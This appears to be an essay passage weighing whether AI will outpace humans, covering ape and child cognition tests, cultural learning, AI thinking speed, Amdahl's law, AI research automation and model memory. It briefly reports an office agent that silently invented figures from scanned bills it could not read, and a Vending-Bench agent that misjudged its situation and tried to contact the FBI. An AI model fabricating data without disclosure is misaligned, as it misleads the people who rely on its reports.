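Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that the similarity of human brains does not show that AI will cross the range of human ability almost at once. Some people think it does, because if the brains of the least and most able people look almost identical, the range between them must be a tiny part of all possible intelligence. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some do hundreds of miles an hour and others can barely move. The slow cars have faults, such as a broken fuel tank, and one could be fixed in an afternoon because somebody has already done nearly all the design work for a fast car. Someone building a car from scratch has no such design to use, so they shouldn't conclude that once their car reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the fastest ones.

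Human brains may vary for a similar reason. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, the size of that variation depends on how fast new mutations appear and how fast natural selection removes them. People would then differ by the same amount whether a better brain was easy or hard to design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living person's, yet AI surpassed dead people long ago without then quickly surpassing living people.

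Her argument covers variation within one species and does not undermine the comparison with chimpanzees, because a chimpanzee is not a faulty human. In a reply to a reader, she accepts that if selection for intelligence was weak, the best chimpanzee and the best human should differ little in design. She does not think this means AI would cross the human range quickly, since that range might be wide. The speed of AI progress is easier to measure directly than to infer from brains. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was very fast, though that is only one test.

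### One set of tests for children and apes

Cell counts don't show what the extra neurons are for. To investigate this, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year and were years away from school. Each child or ape did 16 tasks with a human experimenter, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks involved keeping track of a hidden reward, judging quantities, and working out causes. The social tasks involved learning a solution by watching someone, communicating by gesture, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

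The team wanted to decide between two hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should lead by about as much on the physical tasks as on the social ones. If humans evolved special skills for learning from each other, young children should lead only on the social tasks.

| Percentage of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
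| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, though the chimpanzees were much better at using a stick. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape species. The largest gap by far was in copying a solution someone had just demonstrated. The percentages mean little on their own, because guessing would get a third or half of the answers right on some tasks and none on others.

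This is a problem for the view that more neurons improve every ability. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 g, according to *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), and a child's brain at two and a half is already more than twice as heavy. Yet the children had no overall advantage on the physical tasks. Defenders of brain scaling can reply that the children's brains were still developing, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Human adults would outscore any ape on these tasks, but the experiment doesn't show how much of their lead comes from teaching and how much from growing up.

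Herrmann and colleagues admit that humans designed and ran the tests, and that other tests might have given other results. Nervousness is unlikely to explain the apes' lower scores, since the children were shyer with new people and objects. It is harder to rule out that humans specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions, because the children also did better on the physical tasks in which they had to judge a cause before touching anything.

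Later work complicates these results. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which performed largely as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* extends the comparison to birds, whose brains are much smaller than an ape's. Either the number of neurons matters less than Herculano-Houzel thinks, or the tests are too coarse to detect what an ape's larger brain can do. The social gap may also be smaller than it looked in 2007. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes how chimpanzees who know an object has been moved will look towards the place where a person who missed the move is about to search for it. This suggests some understanding of false beliefs.

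### Degree or kind

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals, however great, "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". The cell counts fit his view well. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) disagreed in *Darwin's mistake*. They accepted that human brains and bodies evolved by continuous steps, but argued that human minds differ sharply from all others in reasoning about relations.

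Many animals can learn a relation that they can see, such as one object being larger than another. People can also compare things by the roles they play, regardless of how they look. A pupil can understand how an atom is like the solar system, although electrons and planets look nothing alike. In a simpler test, the subject sees two identical shapes, AA, and has to choose whether BB or CD goes with them. The correct answer is BB, because its two shapes are also identical to each other. Pigeons and baboons had managed versions of this test with large arrays of pictures, but did much worse when the arrays shrank to a few pictures. Penn and his co-authors suspected that the animals were reacting to how varied the display looked. They were just as sceptical about mind-reading in apes, since a chimpanzee could learn how a staring rival tends to behave without any idea of what the rival sees. They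 also thought that the difference between human and animal minds ran too deep for language or culture alone to explain.

Fagot and Thompson (2011), in *Generalized relational matching by guinea baboons*, then trained 29 baboons on the version with pairs, and six learned it after many thousands of trials. If baboons can learn to match relations with enough practice, their difference from humans on this task is practical. But nobody has trained a baboon to understand the comparison between an atom and the solar system, so there may still be a fundamental difference on more abstract comparisons.

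If Penn and his co-authors are right that humans owe their position to a particular new ability, more hardware alone would not produce a mind as far above people as people are above apes. That would take another new ability of the same sort, and nobody knows whether one exists. Holyoak, one of the co-authors, later helped to weaken a different argument that might be drawn from their view, that machines will fall short of people because they cannot reason about relations. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) gave the language model GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem, and it matched or beat university students on most of them. Other researchers found that its scores fell more than people's did when they altered the problems in unfamiliar ways. Still, the model had acquired much of this ability from training on text, without anyone designing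 it in.

### Knowledge across many minds

On the cultural account, people are powerful mainly because they learn from each other and keep what they learn. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, collected much of the evidence in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One case is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Local Aboriginal people lived well there and showed the explorers how to eat nardoo, a fern. The explorers did not prepare it in the traditional way, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1, and grew weaker however much they ate. Burke and Wills both died. They were as intelligent as the people around them, but they lacked a method that nobody could have worked out in a few weeks.

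History also counts against the idea that brains alone separated humans from other apes, because most of the growth in human power came after the brain had stopped growing. Human brains have been about their present size for at least 200,000 years, while farming began about 12,000 years ago and industry less than 300 years ago.

Copying has to be accurate for knowledge to build up. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* explains that great apes who watch someone use a tool attend mainly to the result, while children also copy the actions. Copying every action can be pointless, but it preserves methods whose purpose the learner doesn't understand, such as those for preparing nardoo.

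In a 2004 paper, *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich worked out how accuracy and group size combine. In his model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most of them end up worse than that person, typically by an amount α. Their results also vary, and β measures how much, so a lucky or inventive learner sometimes ends up better than the teacher. The expected change in the best person's skill from one generation to the next is

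−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. More learners mean more chances of an improvement. Suppose α is seven times β. Skill then grows only if there are more than about 620 learners, and a smaller group slowly forgets what it knew. If better teaching halves α, 19 learners are enough. In this example a modest gain in accuracy does as much as a thirtyfold increase in numbers.

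Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its few thousand inhabitants appear to have given up bone tools and fishing. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen et al., 2016) argues that the archaeological evidence for a link between population size and cultural complexity is weak. Laboratory evidence is clearer, but further from real life. In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Muthukrishna and colleagues had people learn an image-editing task over ten "generations" of participants. Skill rose from one generation to the next when newcomers could learn from five predecessors, but not when they could learn from only one. By the end, everyone with five predecessors was better at the task than everyone with one. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe a society as a "collective brain",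 whose rate of invention depends on how many minds it links, how accurately they pass things on and how much they differ.

Culture may also have made individuals cleverer. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, found that zoo orangutans of the Sumatran species, which is more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than those of the closely related but more solitary Bornean species. If a good brain is more useful to animals that can learn from others, evolution will tend to improve brains and social learning together, and we cannot cleanly separate the effects of brains and culture in humans.

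### What culture would mean for AI

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses the cultural account to argue against the idea that a machine slightly cleverer than people would quickly overpower them. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks from across the oceans. Grace writes that human-level intelligence by itself gets you "nearly nothing", perhaps a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes. She argues that a machine twice as clever as any person would get a larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy, rather than technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on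 it. Grace allows for exceptions where the result depends entirely on the best single mind, as it may with a very hard mathematical problem.

Her argument is strong against one machine working alone but much weaker against many machines that learn from each other. She says herself that a set of AI systems more capable than a large number of people might make great progress. Developers can copy a model's weights exactly, so nothing is lost and α in Henrich's formula is zero. But if the copies also know the same things, β is zero too, and the formula gives no change. To add to their knowledge, copies would have to find out different things and pass them on, and how well they can do this is a separate question.

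AI also starts from the culture that humans already hold. Training on text gave it, within months, much of what people took thousands of years to learn. But this shared knowledge limits what we can predict from the chimpanzee comparison. Humans pulled ahead of animals that had almost no accumulated knowledge and could not use ours. AI would compete with people who can read the same texts and who also know things that nobody has written down. Grace mentions habits, customs and the know-how built into a factory, though her best guess is that machines will be better than people at both absorbing knowledge and coordinating.

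She expects AI systems at around human level to add to the shared stock of knowledge, for the same reason that a household sells its labour instead of trying to build its own civilisation. As long as they do, people benefit from what the machines discover. People would stop benefiting if a company or the systems themselves kept the discoveries private, or if the discoveries came faster than people could learn to use them. Their position would then be more like that of chimpanzees, who live alongside a growing body of knowledge they can't use.

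## Speed

The most common argument that AI will think faster than people compares neurons with processors. In the list of digital advantages that AI Impacts reprinted, Bostrom puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 signals a second and the rate of a modern microprocessor at about 2 billion steps a second, which makes the processor ten million times faster. If thought sped up by the same factor, a machine would do a year of human thinking in about three seconds.

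Bostrom uses the figures in that passage to argue that the brain has to do many things in parallel, because neurons are so slow that anything it does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence. This limit explains why people are bad at long calculations. We can't work out from neuron speed alone how long a computer needs for one thought, because that also depends on how many steps the thought takes.

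### Clock speed and thinking speed

Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates how long a language model takes to produce a token on Nvidia's A100 AI chip. The chip's clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but fetching a number from even the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. A language model works by multiplying large tables of numbers. Including all the delays, each multiplication takes at least 4.5 millionths of a second, which is more than 6,000 ticks, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 millionths of a second. A typical model has around 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and each layer can't start until the one before it finishes. At 100 millionths of a second each, 200 multiplications in a row take about a fiftieth of a second per token.

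The processor's clock ticks about 28 million times while the model produces that one token, so the number of steps required uses up most of the processor's speed advantage over a neuron. The chip can serve many users during the same fiftieth of a second, which increases its total output but doesn't get anyone an answer sooner, because the model must finish each token in an answer before starting the next.

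Better models also tend to be slower. GPT-4 took longer to produce each token than GPT-3.5, but Erdil thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on a demanding task, because fast tokens are of little use if the answer is wrong. He added that a calculator would count as a faster thinker than GPT-4 if only output speed mattered.

Erdil prefers to compare the total amount of arithmetic. He puts the brain at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the same as Nvidia's later H100 chip, though the brain uses 20 watts and the chip 700. The models of the time needed between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, so a computer with the brain's capacity could in principle have run them at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concluded that these models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. One critic replied that the chip's figure is a count of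 usable results, while the brain's is an estimate of its internal activity. The brain's figure may show how much computation it would take to simulate every neuron, but there could be a way to reach the same answers with much less.

The same critic defended the comparison between neurons and processors as a rough sign of how much room there is for improvement. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01. Chips already run close to the limits set by heat and physics, while brains run far below them, so anyone who got the brain's methods to work on a chip could probably run them much faster. An AI chip engineer proposed building a separate circuit for every weight in a model. For a model the size of GPT-3.5, he estimated that this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100 and run about a million times faster than a brain. Erdil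 objected that a signal could not cross such a large chip quickly enough. The engineer answered that he would spread the circuits over thousands of chips, but accepted that nobody would build it for now, because slower hardware that many users share earns more money.

This exchange leaves the ten-million figure with little value as an estimate of how fast AI thinks today, but it suggests that physics permits much faster AI and that the obstacle is cost.

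Another participant claimed that whenever AI has managed to do a task, it has done it far faster than people. Erdil's counterexample was chess in 1997, when a program on an ordinary computer needed vastly more time per move than the top players to match them. Human-level AI could arrive in the same way, with quality first and speed some years later, especially if reaching that quality requires searching through many possible answers. Premise 2 would then be false for a while, at least for speed.

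### Words per minute

Erdil's calculation gives about 50 tokens a second, which is still close to the speed of the best models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* reports 54 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra and 52 for Claude Opus 5, both at their highest effort settings. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reports 78 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token. Chips have improved a lot since the A100, so developers seem to have used most of the improvement for better models and more users rather than faster answers.

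GPT-6 Astra writes about 2,400 words a minute, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives figures for human typing and speech, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives one for reading.

| Human activity | Words per minute | GPT-6 Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by an advanced typist | 120 | 20 times |
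| Speaking at a pace listeners can follow comfortably | 160 | 15 times |
| Reading non-fiction | 238 | 10 times |

A lead of 10 to 20 times is large, but it is about a million times smaller than the hardware comparison suggests. It is also only a rough guide to how soon a job gets done. The typist is copying a manuscript, and composing one takes a person much longer, so the lead may be larger for original writing. But a model at a high effort setting may write pages of reasoning before it answers, which reduces its lead. In the time-per-task ranking on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, the quickest models all run at low effort, and none of them is among the most intelligent.

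Long documents cause another delay. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* reports that four 2026 models all took longer to produce their first token when they had more text to read. With the two GPT models, each additional stretch of text added more delay than the one before, while with the two Claude models each stretch added nearly the same delay.

Customers can also pay for speed. In February 2026, Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost $225 per million output tokens with very long inputs, six times the ordinary price of $37.50 (Willison 2026). A company or government that badly needed an answer could therefore get it faster than the usual speed figures suggest.

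### Ten bits per second

Words are an awkward unit for comparing tasks such as typing and solving a puzzle, so the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister used bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, 20 such answers can pick out one thing from about a million. A player needs a few seconds to think of that thing, so the player's rate is 10 bits a second or less.

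The typist in the table strikes ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first memorise which of its 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible arrangements they have. A record holder memorised one in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. Professional players of the computer game StarCraft manage about 10 bits a second, and a champion at memorising strings of zeros and ones about 5. The senses take in around a billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister call the ratio of this rate to the rate of human behaviour perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

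The estimate depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate includes only differences that change the result of the task, such as which key someone presses but not how hard. Zheng and Meister also list a published estimate of 39 bits a second for speech, well above their own round number. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) gives only 13 for English conversation, because it accounts for how well a listener can predict each word from the previous ones. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which may involve far more information. Xie and Alanwar accept the figure for language, reading and deliberate choice, which are the activities that matter most for remote work at a computer.

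Calculated in the same way as the typist's, GPT-6 Astra's output is about 200 bits a second, again 20 times the human rate. Deutsch expects the technology that speeds up AI to speed up human thought as well, but the measurements in bits give a reason to doubt that people can catch up. The cube players took in information at about the same rate as typists put it out, so slow fingers are not the main problem. Elon Musk hopes that brain implants made by his company Neuralink will let people communicate with AI much faster than their fingers allow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second. If they are right, implants will not let people close the gap in speed.

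### Agents and workers on the same jobs

The most direct way to compare speeds is to give people and AI the same job. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) did this with office tasks such as analysing data, preparing slides and designing a logo. The AI workers were agents, language models that can use software and carry out a job in many steps. Their general approach was similar to the human one, with 83% of the steps matching, almost always in the same order. But people worked in programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while the agents wrote code for nearly everything, even visual design.

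On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the estimated costs for two of the agents were $0.94 and $2.39. However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and some of their failures were hard to spot. One agent could not read scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and entered them in a spreadsheet without saying so.

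The speed comparison excludes the jobs that agents failed, which were presumably harder for them, and the costs exclude human checking. But even if half the agents' work had to be thrown away, the more expensive agent would cost less than $5 per successful task. The success rates are also out of date, because these two agents used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are much less capable than the models of 2026.

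People who used AI for a single step of their work, such as suggesting ideas for a design, finished 24.3% faster than people who worked without it. Those who handed over the whole job took 17.7% longer, partly because they had to find and correct mistakes in work they had not done themselves. An AI that works 8.5 times as fast as a person can therefore slow a project down if someone has to check everything it does.

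### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. If a share *p* of the time goes to work that becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Take a project that lasts 100 days, with 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting for experiments or other people. If thinking becomes 50 times faster, the 60 days shrink to 1.2, but the 40 days of waiting remain. The project now takes 41.2 days, so it is about 2.4 times as fast. Even a mind that thought instantly would need 40 days, a gain of 2.5 times.

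| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 50 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 8.5 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 34 times | 100 times |

The machine's speed hardly matters in the first row of the table but matters a great deal in the last. Speed should therefore give AI the greatest advantage in work it can do almost entirely on a computer, such as writing software, hacking or trading shares, and a much smaller one in building factories or testing drugs.

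Waiting also takes up a growing share of the time that remains, rising from 40% to 97% in the 100-day project. When the wait is for a person's approval, the company has a strong reason to stop asking. Gwern argues in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* that as people's software gets faster, the human part of the work eventually takes up nearly all the time. An AI only slightly better than a person at using the software then becomes worth a lot of money. This matters for premise 4 because human oversight is one of the slow parts that a faster competitor would be tempted to remove.

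### Gwern's time chamber

Gwern's essay starts with a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Its door opens once a day, but a year passes inside between openings, so the occupants live 365 times as fast as everyone else. Gwern could find surprisingly few uses for the room, and concludes that a world with such rooms would look much like ours. The occupants still age a year. They have only the food, books and equipment they took in, and if they forget something or follow a bad idea, nobody can help them for a year. Programmers might come out with a year's worth of improvements to a phone's software, but people outside would still have to test them and send them to customers. Medical researchers inside could not run a trial on patients outside.

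The room is most useful when being first matters more than the cost. A hedge fund might pay millions for its analysts to do a year of research before the market opens the next day.

Gwern suspects that many people who doubt that speed would make AI powerful imagine it locked in this room. But an emulated brain, a working copy of a human brain in software, would escape most of its drawbacks. It could use the internet at any time, although a page that took one second to load would feel like a six-minute wait. While it waited, it could switch to another task or slow itself down. It would not age, so it could spend decades of subjective time earning a dozen doctorates. The ordinary economy would supply its electricity and spare parts. All of this also applies to other kinds of AI.

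Gwern's reply deals with isolation, but a two-year drug trial still takes two years. By switching tasks, a fast mind can keep a hundred trials going and think about each one when its results come in, which produces more drugs but none of them sooner. Amdahl's law also assumes the mix of work stays the same, and a fast thinker might change it by planning experiments more carefully or replacing some of them with simulations. How often that is possible varies by field, and nobody has measured it for AI that thinks much faster than people.

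### The slow corporation

AI research is the field where greater speed would matter most, because better AI could then do the next round of research. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, try to estimate the effect by imagining three companies with the same total computing power:

- NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. It has 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work.
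- SlowCorp has 800 people and one week. None of them is better than the median researcher at NormalCorp.
- AutomatedCorp has 200,000 workers, all as good as the best human researchers, and 50 years.

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Working around the clock accounts for about a factor of three, and better coordination for some of the rest, so the researchers would have to think at most about 17 times as fast as people. Today's models already produce text faster than people by a similar factor, though they are not yet as good as the best researchers.

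Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need only about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. If so, he argues, the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should bring a similar gain. He expects research on better algorithms to go at least ten times faster, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why more speed stops helping at just the speed human researchers happen to work.

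One possible explanation is that a week is hardly enough to start a project, so SlowCorp may lose more from having so little time than AutomatedCorp gains from having so much. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that this makes some difference. They also allow for large teams getting in each other's way by counting a workforce 50 times as large as worth only about three times as much.

The strongest objection is that AI companies may have about as many researchers as their computing power can support. Similarly, a farmer with a fixed amount of land would harvest much less with a hundredth of the water, but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt answers that the computing power available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and is still useful. In the LessWrong discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump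 for AI R&D* (2025), a commenter replied that the important quantity is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest current models, which has not grown in the same way. If nobody had been allowed to run anything larger than AlexNet, extra computing power might well have stopped helping.

By Amdahl's law, AutomatedCorp can work 20 times as fast as NormalCorp only if its total wait for experiments is at most 5% of the time NormalCorp's whole research programme takes. Better researchers might achieve this by learning more from smaller experiments. Greenblatt also supposes that by then, improved algorithms would let experiments on fairly capable models use much less compute. His thought experiment is a good reason not to assume that the speedup would be small, but the figure of 20 is a guess.

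Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* examines two limits on such a speed-up. A fixed amount of computing power restricts how many experiments a company can run at once, and training a new generation of models can take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress. It also finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, so AI systems able to do all the research might keep accelerating progress even without more computers. But if a company releases one new model a year and spends three months training it, faster research can raise that to at most four a year unless the company also shortens the training.

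Other sciences would probably gain less. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* points out that much research outside AI needs physical work, such as work in biology laboratories, which will be slow to automate. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* also notes that research may need equipment and laboratories as well as researchers.

### From faster work to finished results

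So far, much of the speed AI adds to coding has not carried through to finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), as described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, Amdahl's law implies that coding had been a little over a third of the work behind a release. This estimate is rough, because activity is not the same as speed and 180% was the largest increase. Downloads may not have kept up simply because people can use only so many programs.

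AI companies show a similar pattern. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026. In September it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, although its own models made the ratings. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its research pace. Even if Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly, with the rest going at the old speed, the whole would have been only about 1.35 times as fast.

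*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* notes that automating parts of research, such as calculation, has not led to a dramatic acceleration. Amdahl's law predicts this, because most of the speedup comes when very little slow work is left. If the share of work that AI could do almost instantly rose from 26% to 90%, the maximum speedup would rise from 1.35 times to 10 times, and at 99% it would be 100 times. A research programme could therefore go on for years with only modest gains from AI and then speed up sharply as the last slow steps disappeared, provided that AI can take over those steps at all.

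## Memory, learning and the cost of training

Some of the slow steps that AI has not yet taken over depend on experience of a particular job, and people are still better than models at turning experience into lasting skill. After six months at a company, an employee knows which customers complain, which files are out of date and what went wrong the last time someone tried to fix them. A language model doing the same job can take in much more text at once and has stored many more facts, but it retains nothing from one day to the next unless somebody saves a record.

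### Working memory

Working memory holds whatever a mind is using, such as the digits of a phone number between reading and dialling it. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed experiments that stopped people from rehearsing or grouping the items they had to remember, and concluded that adults can hold about four. Practice doesn't increase the number of items much, but it makes each one larger, so a chess master can remember a whole position as a few familiar patterns.

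The nearest equivalent in a language model is the context window. Several leading models of 2026 accept a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, the length of eight or nine novels. For each new token, the model scores the earlier tokens in the window, and the scores determine how much each earlier token influences the result. A person who has just read eight novels remembers the plots but has to go back to the books for almost everything else. The model's advantage is practical rather than fundamental, because the person can still look things up.

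A model that accepts a million tokens doesn't necessarily use them well. The easiest test hides one odd sentence in a long text and asks about it, and a model can often find the sentence just by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) removed the matching words. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden, where the opera house stands. All 13 models tested were said to handle at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half of what they scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

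Newer models do much better. In another test, the window contains a long conversation in which the user asks several times for nearly the same thing, such as a poem about tapirs, and the model then has to reproduce one of the answers, such as the third poem. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported a score of 76% with eight such requests in a million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the previous September, had scored 18.5%. So a 2026 model can look things up across a very long text, but it makes enough mistakes that someone has to check important answers. Results also depend on what the surrounding software keeps in the window, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

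### Stored knowledge

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, used experiments on reading and recognising pictures to estimate how fast people take in information that they later retain. From this rate, he estimated that people have retained about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, by middle age. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, but holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, a hundred times Landauer's figure.

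Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024) trained small models on invented biographies and found that a model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. If this also holds for a model as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro, its 1.6 trillion weights could store about 3.2 trillion bits, or 32 times the higher estimate for a brain. The two figures are not directly comparable, because much of what people remember, such as how to ride a bicycle or what a friend's voice sounds like, never appears in text.

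Exam questions give a more direct comparison. GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) is a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a doctorate in the relevant subject, or were working on one, got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they spent over half an hour on each question and could use the web. By early 2026 the best models scored above 90% on Diamond, its most widely used subset. One copy of a model can therefore answer questions that would otherwise need a panel of specialists.

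A model can't always use its stored facts as flexibly as a person can. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Models had no such trouble when both names were in the context window. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the experiment shows that a fact stored in the weights can be harder for a model to use than the same fact in the context window.

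### Why the weights stay fixed

During training, a program gives the model some text and compares its prediction of the next token with the real one. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely next time. After trillions of tokens, the company releases the model and the adjustments stop. Later conversations add text to the context window but don't change the weights.

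The company could keep adjusting the weights while the model was in use, but new training tends to damage what the model learned earlier, because the same weights store many things at once. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) demonstrated this in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* by teaching a small network sums that involve adding one, and then sums that involve adding two. After a few rounds of the new sums, the network got the old ones wrong. A child who learns to add two does not forget how to add one. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples with new ones, but this makes every update more expensive.

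Developers also have commercial reasons to keep weights fixed. Millions of customers use the same weights, so anything a model learned from one company's documents might appear in its answers to a competitor. Separate weights for each customer would prevent this, but chips work most efficiently when they serve many users with one set. A developer would also need to repeat its safety tests whenever the model learned something important. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages within a day of its launch, and Microsoft took it offline.

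Most workarounds keep the lessons outside the weights. An agent can write notes in a file, and a search program can put the relevant notes into the context window when a similar job comes up. If the window fills up, the agent can write a summary and continue from it. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small amount of new material, often by adding extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They also release new models every few months, with training data that covers more recent events.

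Patel argued in a 2025 essay that notes are a poor substitute for learning. He imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and handing the next student written instructions. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions were. The example is most convincing for skills that are hard to put into words. But in much office work, a good handbook gets a new employee quite far, and a model can reread the whole handbook before every task.

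### Tests of long-term memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scored models on ten abilities from research on human intelligence. GPT-5 got 57% overall but 0% for storing new long-term memories. The 0% score follows almost directly from the model's fixed weights, and is weak evidence of how well a model can manage with notes.

*LongMemEval* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the workarounds with 500 questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant. Some required the assistant to combine details from several conversations, or to notice that the user had since moved house or changed a habit. Commercial chat assistants and models with long context windows lost about 30% of their accuracy when they had to remember information across many conversations.

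An agent may also have the right information in memory and still not act on it sensibly. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending-machine business for months of simulated time, with files for notes. The best model made more money on average than the one person who tried it. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, for instance because it misread a delivery date and never recovered. One agent concluded that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. These breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them.

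Other researchers are trying to make models learn by updating their weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write study notes about a passage and then trained it on them. Without seeing the passage again, it answered 47% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones, the same problem McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989.

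All these tests date from 2025, and the models in them are now well behind the best. But in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch tried six newer models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led Epoch's capability index. The models' lack of experience at Epoch may be part of the reason, but a model can fall short of an employee in many other ways.

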